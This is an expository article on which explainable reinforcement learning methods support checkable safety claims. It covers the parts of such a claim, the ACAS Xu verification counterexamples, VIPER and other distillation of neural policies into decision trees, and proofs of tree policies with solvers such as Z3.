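# Safety of explainable reinforcement learning methods: which approaches yield verifiable safety claims

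## What a safety claim about a learned policy has to state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), chooses an action, and then receives a new state and a number (the reward). Training adjusts the agent to maximize the total reward over time. The result is a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action.

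Explainable reinforcement learning aims to make learned policies understandable to people. Some methods train a policy in a readable form, such as a short list of rules. Others leave the policy as it is and add an explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field.

An operator can understand why a robot turns left without knowing whether it will ever hit someone. An explanation helps a person form or give up a belief about a policy. A proof or statistical bound covers a stated set of situations, whether or not anyone understands the policy. Explainable methods differ in how much they help with proofs and bounds, and that help is hard to judge without knowing what a checkable safety claim contains.

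### Why deep policies are hard to read

Researchers describe the agent's setting as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function. Many versions add a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action.

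The transition function is the environment model, and any proof about what happens over many steps depends on it. The reward function is a poor substitute for a safety requirement. Suppose a delivery robot earns 8 points per trip on a careful route and 12 on a fast one, and loses 100 points in a crash. If the fast route leads to a crash on 2 trips in 100, it still averages 10 points per trip, so a well-trained agent will take it.

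The Q-learning algorithm estimates, for every pair of state and action, the total reward that the agent can expect after taking that action in that state. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives a table of these estimates as a simple case of a readable policy, since with few states and actions a user can look up why the agent prefers one action to another.

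A table of this kind is impractical when the state is a camera image or a set of continuous measurements, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. The network computes the action through a long chain of multiplications by learned weights, and hardly any of the intermediate numbers represent anything a person could name.

Even small networks can be hard to interpret. ACAS Xu, a system under development, gives unmanned aircraft turn advisories so that they avoid other aircraft. Its designers first computed a huge table of advisories from a Markov decision process. A set of neural networks then replaced the table, using about a thousandth of the space. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, that turn seven inputs into one of five advisories. These networks are tiny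 by current standards, but nobody can tell from their weights when the aircraft will turn.

### Kinds of explanation

Saulières found no agreed way to classify the methods that address this problem, but two distinctions recur. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents with several objectives, describes both. Intrinsic methods restrict the policy itself to a structure that people can follow, such as a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action), while post-hoc methods interpret a finished policy, usually a network. Either kind of method can give global explanations, which describe the agent's overall behaviour, or local ones, which account for a single decision, for example by identifying what would have had to differ for the agent to choose another action.

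These labels often don't show whether the policy a person reads is the policy that runs, which matters for safety. Saulières counts 88 works on readable policies. In 54, the researchers train a single policy that is readable by its form. In the other 34, they train a surrogate, a readable copy of an opaque policy, and half of those surrogates are decision trees. If the operator deploys the copy, everything a reader learns from it applies directly. If the operator keeps running the opaque policy and uses the copy as an illustration, what the reader learns applies only to the extent that the two agree, and they may well disagree in the rare states where accidents happen.

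### The six parts of a claim

A safety claim about a learned policy has to state which version of the policy it covers and under what conditions. Without these limits, a claim such as "the agent avoids obstacles" cannot be refuted, because a defender can always reply that the agent that crashed was an older version, or that the floor was wet. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international standard on assurance cases (structured arguments that a system has some property; a safety case is one kind), gives examples of claims that include their limits. In one, a memory board's failure rate is below one in a thousand per year; in another, a certificate is valid until a given date.

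A safety claim about a learned policy must include six things before an outsider can check it. The obstacle claim below includes all six, though the robot and its figures are invented.

| Part of the claim | "The agent avoids obstacles", written out |
|---|---|
| Policy | The network in release 3.2 of the robot's software, exactly as it runs on the robot, with random exploration switched off |
| Safety property | The robot's hull never comes within 10 cm of an obstacle |
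| Starting states | At rest anywhere in the loading hall, at least 1 m from every obstacle |
| Horizon | 60 seconds, which is 600 decisions |
| Environment model | Obstacles stand still, the floor is dry, distance readings are wrong by at most 2 cm, top speed is 2 m/s |
| Strength | Proof: no run within these limits violates the property |

The last row could have held a weaker claim, such as a probability bound (at most one run in 1,000 violates the property, with 95% confidence) or a test result (3,000 simulated runs produced no violation). The test result supports the bound if the runs were drawn independently and at random from the stated starting states, but not if somebody picked them by hand. The weakest would be a human judgement, for example that two engineers watched recordings, studied the explanations and consider the robot safe. The ISO standard allows such claims too, and one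 of its examples is a safety panel's view that all hazards are appropriately managed. An outsider can check that the panel met and what it looked at, but needs other evidence to check whether the panel was right.

Bak and Tran's study of ACAS Xu illustrates the parts of a safety claim. The policy is the set of 45 networks. The property is that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while lacking vertical separation. They start more than 60,760 feet apart, with the system's own aircraft flying at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. The analysis has no fixed time horizon and follows every encounter until it ends, checking once per second. The environment model assumes favorable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the system's own aircraft obeys each advisory at once.

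They tried to prove the claim but found violations, usually in under a minute. When they restricted the system's own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they could prove it, in 32 minutes and over 3.7 million cases. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the proof failed again, and they found a near collision at 964.1. So the claim "the networks are safe for fast aircraft" would be true or false depending on the minimum speed, which it doesn't state.

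### Sound, complete, and what a counterexample is worth

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines the basic verification question as whether every input x in a set X produces an output f(x) in a set Y of acceptable outputs. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. A verifier, the program that checks the property, answers "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Its proofs can be trusted only if it is sound, meaning that the property holds whenever it answers "holds". It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and answers "violated" only when the property is violated.

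Safety depends on soundness, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. It is harder to be both sound and useful. Exact computation is often too slow, so many verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and probably some impossible ones.

Suppose that for all sensor readings with an obstacle ahead, a network's score for "forward" lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and its score for "left" lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The robot takes the action with the higher score, so it never drives forward in these cases. If the verifier computes looser bounds of 0 to 0.45 and 0.47 to 1, they don't overlap, so the proof still holds. If the bounds are 0 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 1, they overlap, and the verifier can't prove the property even though it is true. The usual remedy is to split the set of inputs into smaller pieces,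 which tightens the bounds on each piece but takes more computation.

The same reasoning applies to whole runs as well as single outputs. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) contains a short soundness proof for a method that over-estimates the reachable set, which is the set of all states that the policy and its environment can enter together. If the estimate contains every reachable state and no dangerous ones, then no reachable state is dangerous. If the user stops the computation early, the estimate will be larger than necessary but will still contain every reachable state.

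A claim of soundness has to state which system it covers. Bak and Tran's method rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before it runs the networks, so that only finitely many cases remain. Their soundness theorem, and hence the proof for fast aircraft, covers only the system with this rounding step. The counterexamples also apply without rounding, because Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks and the near collisions still happened.

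Assumptions also affect proofs and counterexamples differently. Assuming perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns makes a proof of safety less impressive but a counterexample more serious, because the networks failed in conditions easier than any real airspace.

### One decision or a whole run

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) sorts the available methods by paradigm, strength of guarantee and temporal scope. Formal methods cover every case, while probabilistic methods estimate how likely a violation is. The guarantee may be, for instance, sound only or sound and complete. Temporal scope, which separates step-wise from multi-step checks, matters most for reading other people's claims.

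A step-wise check covers one decision at a time. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead and can go forward, left or right. The verifier checks that "forward" never gets the highest score in that state or in any state that differs from it by a little sensor noise. This check doesn't use an environment model, so errors in such a model can't affect it. A multi-step check covers the closed loop, in which the policy and environment act on each other. It requires that the robot never enters a collision state from any permitted starting state.

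A policy can pass the first kind of check and still fail the second. Suppose the step-wise property is "whenever there is an obstacle within 2 m ahead, turn", and the policy satisfies it in every state. The robot drives at 2 m/s and needs 1.5 seconds to steer clear of an obstacle, during which it covers about 3 m. It starts turning when the obstacle is 2 m away and keeps turning, as the property requires, but still hits the obstacle.

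The property should have specified 4 m, but the person writing it can only know that 4 m is enough by reasoning about how the speed and the turning time combine. That is still a multi-step argument about an environment model, made by that person instead of the verifier.

The same problem occurs in the real ACAS Xu networks. Bak and Tran note that most research on verifying them has dealt with properties of a single network execution, for example that the system commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. In one of their counterexamples, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to avoid a near collision. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system steers it back in. In a third, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, when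 the numerical value of the angle between the aircraft jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump is the cause. A list of plausible single-decision properties could easily miss this failure.

Multi-step checks require far more computation than step-wise checks and are less common. Marzari and colleagues include only three multi-step methods in their comparative table, and they report that multi-step verification has no standardised benchmarks. The phrase "formally verified policy" therefore probably refers to a step-wise result unless the text names an environment model.

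Three families of technique do most of the work on either kind of claim:

- Logical solving turns the policy and the negation of the property into one set of constraints and searches for a solution. A solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the property holds. In the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the network.
- Reachability analysis pushes a whole set of inputs or states through the policy, and through the environment model where there is one, and compares the resulting set with the unsafe one.
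- Probabilistic model checking is for environments with chance in them. It combines a finite environment model with a fixed policy and computes the probability that a run violates a property written in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "never" and "eventually".

Formal verification methods can all run out of time or memory on a realistic system. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note that formal verification may be impossible for complex systems. They review three tasks that can be done with a simulator instead: searching for a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

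Bak and Tran's comparison shows how much weaker this evidence can be. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes and were closing vertically, the batches averaged 0.07 near collisions each. Most batches therefore found none, even though the system was already known to be unsafe. Across all 150 million of these runs, no near collision occurred with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, while the systematic search had found one at 964 feet per second.

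The designers' earlier simulation tests included sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders, which Bak and Tran's model leaves out. The strength of a safety claim is separate from its realism, and in practice people often give up some of one to gain more of the other.

### Readable and verifiable are different properties

Whether people can read a policy and whether it can be verified are separate questions. The ACAS Xu case shows that an opaque policy can be verified. Bak and Tran's method only has to run the networks on rounded inputs, so the number and type of layers make no difference. The proof succeeded for fast aircraft, though it did not explain why the networks prefer left over right.

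People can't always tell whether a policy is safe by reading it. The rule "Turn when there is an obstacle within 2 m" is easy to read, but a robot that follows it will crash if it is moving too fast to turn in time. A reader can't predict this without knowing the robot's speed and turning time. Policies also become harder to read as they grow. Saulières mentions a method that replaces the neural network with sets of logical clauses. Each clause is readable, but the method needs so many that the policy becomes harder to interpret. The original ACAS Xu table must have had the same problem, since anyone could inspect a single entry but the whole table was too large to understand.

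*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats formal reachability and explainability as separate topics, but each can sometimes help with the other. One explanation method in Saulières's survey shows the user a state in which a policy breaks a formal requirement, so the verifier's counterexample is itself the explanation. A person who reads a policy may also spot a suspicious rule and learn from it which property is worth checking.

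A simpler policy may also help both the reader and the verifier, since each has fewer cases to go through. But a person gives up after a few dozen rules, while Bak and Tran's program worked through 3.7 million cases in about half an hour, so a policy that is small enough for a program to check can still be far too big for a person to read. Each method has to be assessed separately for whether it produces policies that suit both, and how much performance is lost in doing so.

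## Copying a neural policy into a decision tree

In a decision tree, each inner node is a question, each leaf is an action, and the depth is the largest number of questions on the way to an action. A person can follow any single decision from top to bottom. Trees also suit verifiers because each question is usually just a comparison of one number with a threshold.

Decision trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning. A neural network improves through many tiny changes to its weights, each of which alters its behaviour a little, whereas a new question near the top of a tree can change the action in half of all states. A common workaround is distillation, which means training a network first and then fitting a simpler policy to its decisions. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known distillation method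 for trees.

### How VIPER works

The simplest way to copy a network is to record it in action and fit a tree to the recorded pairs of state and action. But the recording contains only states that the network visits. Once the tree makes a mistake, it may enter a state unlike any in its training data and make a worse one. An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, deals with this by letting the student act and then looking up what the teacher would have done in the same states. VIPER builds on DAGGER and works in rounds:

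1. Run the current tree in the environment for several episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network acts.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the network would take there, and add these pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state a weight that reflects how much a wrong action could cost there.
4. Draw a new training set from all the data, picking states with probability proportional to their weights.
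5. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly looks for the question that best separates the actions.
6. After the last round, keep the tree that did best in validation.

For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 episodes each.

The weight of a state s is V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a). V(s) is the expected total reward from s onwards if the network chooses every action. Q(s,a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a first and the network chooses every later action. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in s.

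In cart-pole, a standard test problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. Suppose 150 steps remain, each worth one point. If the pole is upright, the network can recover from a wrong push and loses perhaps one point, so the weight is 1. If the pole is leaning and a wrong push makes it fall two steps later, the weight is 148. VIPER then draws the second state 148 times as often as the first, so CART will choose questions that lead to the correct push in that state.

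Bastani and colleagues also constructed a case in which the student that copies the network with fewer mistakes is the worse choice. An agent stands in a corridor with the best reward behind an exit near the left end and a slightly smaller reward at the right end. The network walks left and takes the exit. A student that always walks left differs from the network at only one step, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. A student that always walks right differs from the network at almost every step but earns nearly the full reward.

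When a network outputs action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability instead. The weight then depends on how much more probable the network's most likely action is than its least likely one, which is a less direct measure of how much the choice of action matters.

### What the performance bound leaves out

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for Q-DAGGER, the general algorithm behind VIPER. Let J be a policy's expected cost, which is its expected total reward with a minus sign, over T steps. With high probability, and after enough rounds, at least one of the students satisfies

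J(student) ≤ J(network) + T·ε + Õ(1).

Here ε is the smallest average weighted error that any single student of the allowed type could achieve on the collected data. Apart from logarithmic factors, the last term doesn't grow with T. The DAGGER bound has u·T·ε in place of T·ε, where ε counts unweighted mistakes and u is the most reward that can be lost through one wrong action. If one mistake can lose all later reward, u is proportional to T and the DAGGER bound grows with T². Q-DAGGER accounts for the lost reward in ε, which stays small as long as the student is accurate in critical states.

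The proof requires a convex loss function, roughly one with no false minima where training can get stuck. Decision trees don't have a convex loss, so VIPER's use of CART is a heuristic, as the VIPER paper acknowledges, and the bound doesn't strictly cover the trees it produces.

Even where the bound applies, it limits lost reward, not unsafe actions. The delivery robot from the previous section earns more reward on average by the fast route than by the careful one, even counting the crashes. If the network takes the careful route and the tree takes the fast one, the tree easily satisfies the bound because it earns more reward on average, even though it crashes.

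### How large the trees get

The trees in Bastani and colleagues' experiments vary enormously in size:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The Atari tree receives seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, that another program extracts from the screen image. DAGGER, which doesn't use the weights, needed 7,967 nodes for the same perfect score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459, so VIPER needed a tree six times as large to gain the last point.

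People probably can't read the larger trees. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, and the half-cheetah tree has 4,879 leaves. At one minute per leaf, reading the first would take over six hours and the second about 81. Researchers who want readable trees set much lower limits. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which extends VIPER to teams of agents, limits trees to a depth of 6, or at most 64 leaves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) uses a depth of 3, or at most eight leaves, and describes a tree of 68 questions as too complex for people to understand.

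Limiting a tree's size can reduce its performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) caps its trees at a size of 1,024 before pruning them further. The copies lose no reward on some tasks, such as the simulated swimmer, but on half-cheetah the reward falls from 8,898 to 5,023, and on a walking robot from 3,917 to 1,815. The paper also notes that a larger tree with understandable questions may be easier to read than a smaller one.

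Large trees are still useful for examining single decisions. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits trees of depth 15 with about 1,800 questions per agent. To find out why an agent turned at a particular moment, an investigator has to read at most 15 of them. The paper also reports which inputs the questions use most often, with distance to the nearest target in 18% of them, and describes this as an audit trail. These counts show which inputs matter, but not what the agent does when a target is near. Verifying that an agent never does something requires checking every leaf, and only a program can do that for trees this large.

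### Searching for a good small tree

If the teacher's policy is too complex for a small tree, imitation may keep the wrong parts of it, and better weights can't fix this. Vos and Verwer demonstrate the problem on Frozen Lake, a grid on which the agent slips at random and has to avoid holes. They computed the best possible policy from the environment model and gave it to VIPER as the teacher, instead of a network. This teacher often crosses the right side of a 12 × 12 grid, so VIPER uses some of its eight leaves for actions on that side. But the small tree rarely gets there and instead falls into holes on the left, where it could have used those leaves.

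OMDT optimises a decision tree directly instead of imitating another policy. It writes the environment model, the shape of the tree and the expected reward into one optimisation problem and gives it to a standard solver. The unknowns are the question at each branch, the action at each leaf, and how often the agent takes each action in each state. The solver looks for the tree with the highest expected reward and, given enough time, proves that no other tree of the same depth does better.

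On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible policy of any size, OMDT scored 0.68 on this grid and VIPER scored 0.19. After two hours per problem, OMDT did at least as well as VIPER on 11 of 13 problems, and on 8 of the 13 its trees of at most seven questions came close to the best possible policy. It proved its tree optimal on only 7 problems. Unlike VIPER, it needs the full transition function, and it scored lower than VIPER on the largest problem, tic-tac-toe with 2,424 states (0.43 against 0.80).

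Later work has raised the limit on size. *SPOT* (2025), for example, combines repeated policy improvement with a search that rules out groups of trees at once. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called dtPaynt. It starts with the set of all trees up to a given depth and computes the best policy that could be put together from their actions, even if no single tree can express it. If that policy is no better than the best tree found so far, the tool discards the set. Otherwise, a logical solver checks whether one tree can express the policy. If so, that tree is the best in the set, and if not, the tool splits the set and continues with the parts.

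The search can find simpler policies that copying the fastest one would miss. In a small maze from the same paper, the fastest policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4, while a policy that takes 13.3 steps needs only depth 2. In a communication protocol with 1.5 million states, dtPaynt reduced an existing tree from 236 questions to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance.

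Whether a loss of 1% is acceptable depends on what the value measures. Suppose the value is the probability of reaching a goal without an accident, and the best policy achieves 0.999 while the small tree achieves 0.990. The tree loses less than 1% of the value but fails ten times as often. This loss is visible because dtPaynt computes each tree's value from the environment model, whereas VIPER estimates performance from sample runs.

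Reading a dtPaynt tree correctly also requires knowing that the agent picks an available action at random when the leaf's action isn't available in the current state. In one model with a million states, dtPaynt found an optimal tree with no questions and only one action, so the agent chooses at random wherever that action is unavailable. A reader who doesn't know this rule would badly misjudge what the agent does.

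Other researchers train trees directly by reinforcement learning, without a network to copy. One approach that Vos and Verwer review replaces each yes-or-no question with a gradual transition, so that the usual training methods work. Restoring the yes-or-no questions after training changes the policy, with no guarantee that the new one performs well. When Vos and Verwer tried such trees on their own test problems, they did no better than random actions. Bastani and colleagues also got poor results with fitted Q-iteration, which refits a tree at every step of training. It earned 104 of 200 points on cart-pole after 200,000 runs. These results cover a few methods on small problems, so they don't show that direct training must fail, but they help explain why copying remains popular.

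### Converting a safe controller exactly

The trees described so far only approximate a network or maximise reward. A tree can keep the safety of an existing safe policy if the conversion is exact. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) starts from controllers that other programs have computed from a model of the environment, with a proof of safety. Each controller is a table that lists the permitted actions for each state, often several, and can have millions of rows.

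Ordinary tree learning stops early because a tree that fits every training example tends to do badly on new ones. dtControl doesn't have this problem, since the table already lists every state of the model, so it keeps splitting until all the states at a leaf can share the same action or set of actions. The tree therefore takes only actions that the table permits in each state. If following the table never leads out of the safe states, following the tree won't either.

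Choosing among the permitted actions can make the tree very small. For one of the controllers, which heats a ten-room building with two heaters, an exact tree for all permitted actions has 8,648 questions. A second technique keeps only one action per state, preferring actions that many states share, and yields a tree with three questions. These involve the temperatures of only two rooms, so the other eight need no sensors.

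A policy can't always be copied into a small decision tree. For an aircraft controller that permits only one action in each of its 2.1 million states, the smallest tree still had over 400,000 leaves.

Keeping only one permitted action per state preserves a property such as "never leave the safe states", but it can break a guarantee that the agent will reach a goal. In *dtControl 2.0* (2021), Ashok and colleagues give the example of a state in which the agent may either stay put or move on. Both actions are safe, but a tree that always stays put never reaches the goal. A milder form of this problem occurs in their cruise control example, where a tree of three nodes replaces a table of 300,000 lines. The tree carries no risk of hitting the car in front, but it only slows down to the minimum speed. A tree with 11 nodes, whose tests come from the equations of motion, keeps every permitted action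 and performs as well as the table.

The original dtControl paper also reports that people reading a small tree for the cruise control model noticed that it made the car brake when the car in front was far away. This happened because the environment model didn't describe the system its designers had intended. A proof that relies on a model can't show that the model is wrong, but a person who knows how cars should behave can see the problem in a few lines of the tree.

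### When the copy is what runs

A tree distilled from a neural network only approximates it, so a proof about the network would not apply to the tree, and usually no such proof exists. The tree can still support a safety claim if the operator deploys it instead of the network. Milani and colleagues test their trees rather than the original networks because they intend to deploy the trees.

The car industry also has a practical motive to copy neural policies into trees. Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues, who include engineers from Bosch, explain in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (2025) that the rules for automotive software make no provision for machine learning and in effect rule out neural networks, while engineers have used look-up tables for decades. The team therefore trained networks to choose gears from three inputs (vehicle speed, engine speed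 and pedal position), sampled each network's decisions at 100 values per input, and fitted trees of different depths to the results.

They then turned the trees into tables. The thresholds in a tree's questions divide the range of each input into intervals. One tree of depth 3 has two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 table entries. In a simulated driving test, the network achieved 46.50 miles per gallon, this tree 40.88 and the existing control logic 38.76. The tree followed the prescribed speeds without a fault, while the other two had eight faults each. Trees of about depth 9 reliably matched their networks, but they need much larger tables.

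The team found one odd entry among the table's 30. At high road speeds with light pressure on the pedal, the table selects eighth gear for every range of engine speed except the highest, where it selects fifth. An engineer can spot this, change the entry and test again. The study includes no formal proof and no tests in a real car, but an engineer can review all 30 entries, and the table they review is the policy that would run.

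### When the network is what runs

The copying introduced the odd gear choice, because when the tree shifted down to fifth during the test, the network stayed in eighth. A tree may also be safe in a state where the network fails. A proof of the tree's safety covers only the tree's actions, so it doesn't show that the network is safe where the two disagree. Bastani and colleagues found an error in their simplified Pong tree that the network didn't make, but they had no way of knowing whether the network made other errors.

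*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) lists three uses for a policy extracted from a network: as the controller, as a safety monitor, or as a layer of explanation. A proof about a tree covers the whole system if the tree is the controller, but none of it if the tree only explains the network's actions. If the tree is used in a monitor that compares the two policies, coverage depends on what the monitor does when they disagree. If it replaces the network's action with the tree's, only the tree's actions are ever carried out, so the proof applies but the network contributes nothing. If it only raises an alarm, the proof covers each run up to the first disagreement.

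Researchers usually measure how close a copy is by its fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the original. The 2026 paper on multi-agent communication, for example, measures fidelity on 20,000 state-action pairs held out of training. Because fidelity describes single decisions, a tree with high fidelity can still disagree with its network at some point in most runs. If the two agree in 99% of steps and disagreements are independent of each other, the probability that they agree throughout a 200-step run is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To agree throughout 99% of such runs, they could differ in only about one step in 20,000.

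Real disagreements aren't independent. They tend to cluster, for instance while the agent stays close to a threshold, so the share of runs with full agreement may well be higher than 13%. Many disagreements are also harmless, but in the corridor example the student differs from its teacher in one step and loses all the reward.

Fidelity can in principle be combined with a proof. If the tree is provably safe, any run in which the network takes the tree's action at every step is safe too, so the network can fail only in runs with a disagreement. With the figures above, this means it fails in at most 87% of runs. Anyone who can run the network often enough to measure this could count the failures directly and get a bound at least as good, because failures occur only in runs with a disagreement, and not in all of those.

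A proof about the tree is guaranteed to hold for the network only if the two match on every input. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to convert a common type of network that chooses from a fixed list of actions into an equivalent tree and remove redundant branches, so a proof about the tree also holds for the network. Verification became up to 21 times faster on one small test problem and up to twice as fast on cart-pole. However, the trees are "soft" decision trees, which Laflamme and colleagues describe as hybrids of trees and networks that can't be turned directly into a look-up table, so the conversion helps more with verification than with human understanding.

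## Proving that a decision tree policy is safe

For a very small example, proving that a tree is safe in the closed loop takes only a few lines. A car is d metres away from an obstacle. At each step it either goes, which reduces d by 2, or stops, which leaves d unchanged. The policy is a tree with one split, which stops the car if d is at most 3 and otherwise makes it go. The policy is safe if d stays above 0 at every step, for every starting distance above 0.

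The tree has two leaves, so there are two cases. If d is above 0 and at most 3, the car stops and d stays above 0. If d is above 3, the car goes and the new gap is d − 2, which is above 1. Either way, a gap above 0 leads to another gap above 0, so the car never hits the obstacle.

An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. It reduces a claim about runs of any length to a check of one step. The proof relies on the environment model, in which "go" covers exactly 2 m.

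If the threshold is lowered from 3 to 1, stopping is still safe, but the car now goes whenever d is above 1. Going leaves a gap of d − 2, which is positive only if d is above 2. At d = 1.5, the car ends up half a metre inside the obstacle. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by subtracting 2 from 1.5. The lowest safe threshold is 2.

A policy may be safe even when an induction fails. Suppose the car with threshold 1 always starts an odd number of metres away. From 5 it goes to 3 and then to 1, where it stops. It never crashes, but "d is above 0" isn't an inductive invariant, because a step from 1.5 would break it. The proof needs the stronger condition that d is a positive odd number. Finding a strong enough condition is often the hard part.

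### Turning the tree into constraints

Nobody wants to go through hundreds of leaves and dozens of steps by hand. Bastani and colleagues leave the cases to a solver. For the car, the solver would look for a gap d before the step and a gap d′ after it that satisfy three conditions:

- d > 0
- either d ≤ 3 and d′ = d, or d > 3 and d′ = d − 2
- d′ ≤ 0

The last condition is the opposite of the safety property. No pair of numbers meets all three conditions, which proves the property. If the threshold were 1, the solver could return the counterexample d = 1.5 and d′ = −0.5.

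Larger trees work the same way. Because each question compares one variable with a threshold, the states that end up at a leaf form a box. In a simple environment, the next state is also a linear function of the current one within each of several regions. A ball, for example, follows one formula in free flight and another when it bounces. Overlaying the boxes and the regions divides the state space into pieces S₁ to Sₖ, each with its own linear formula Bᵢ for the next state. The encoding uses a separate copy of the state variables for every time step t, and requires for every piece i:

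if sₜ is in Sᵢ, then sₜ₊₁ = Bᵢsₜ.

Combining this with the starting states and the negated property gives one large formula of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Bastani and colleagues give the formula to Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver. Z3 either returns a complete failing run or proves that the property holds for every one of the infinitely many starting states.

### A tree with a perfect score that could still lose

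Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the Atari version of Pong, so they couldn't prove anything about whole games. They wrote a simplified version instead, with a field 30 units wide and 20 high and a paddle 8 units long. The ball bounces off the top, the sides and the paddle without losing speed, and the player loses if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle. The state is five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position.

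The claim that the player never loses has no time limit, so proving it requires an inductive argument. Bastani and colleagues set out to show that a ball in the upper half of the field always returns to the upper half within 40 steps. If so, the player survives until the ball returns, and the same argument applies again. They get 40 by assuming that the ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so it needs at most 40 steps to travel 20 units down and 20 up, and without a minimum speed no fixed number of steps would be enough.

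VIPER's 31-node tree for this game got the maximum reward in tests, but Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it.

The team examined this run by hand and found a region of states where the tree took a clearly bad action. They added a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. A second repair kept the original tree but lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. For each repair, the solver proved that the player never loses. Each verification took just under 5 seconds.

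The longer paddle changes the environment, so that proof is about a slightly different game. For a physical robot, a similar repair would mean rebuilding the hardware. The added question changes only the policy, and it was easy to add because people could see which part of the tree was at fault. But they knew where to look only because the solver had found a failing run. The problem had not shown up in the test games, and the tree's small size had not made it obvious.

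### Ten steps of cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues also verified a cart-pole tree with a single decision node. Its task was to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole up. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, all of which start between −0.05 and 0.05. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole never leans further than a set limit.

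This proof covers only the first ten steps, although the tree has to balance the pole for 200 steps to earn the full reward. It also replaces the real equations of motion, which contain sines and cosines, with linear ones. The linear equations are accurate while the pole is nearly upright, but the proof doesn't bound their error, so strictly speaking it applies only to the linear system.

A tree can pass a ten-step safety check and still fail later. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) used VIPER to produce 21 cart-pole trees with at most 128 leaves each. They could not prove that any of the trees keeps the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart on its track for 200 steps. By sampling 100 million starting states, they found actual failures in 20 of the 21 trees.

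They then compared three of these trees with three trees that another method had trained directly. All six had near-perfect rewards and passed the ten-step check, but one could be verified for only 27 steps, and another failed from 12 of the 100 million sampled starts. A test with 1,000 random episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure. At that rate, a fleet that makes a million runs a day would have a failure about once every eight days, though the rate may be acceptable for a toy.

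### Proving that the pole comes to rest

In control theory, a controller is stable if the system returns to its target state from every nearby state. Bastani and colleagues trained a network on the cart-pole task with a reward that only required keeping the pole from falling, which a controller can do without ever bringing the pole to rest. The decision tree copied from the network earned a perfect reward, but neither the tree nor the network was stable.

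They therefore extracted another tree from a different teacher, a classical control method that computes its actions from the equations of motion. This tree also has only one question, but each leaf contains a linear formula for the force on the cart instead of a fixed action.

The standard way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. The energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction behaves similarly. For example, suppose the state is a single number x that changes at the rate −x. Then V = x² is a Lyapunov function, because it changes at the rate 2x · (−x) = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at the target, x = 0.

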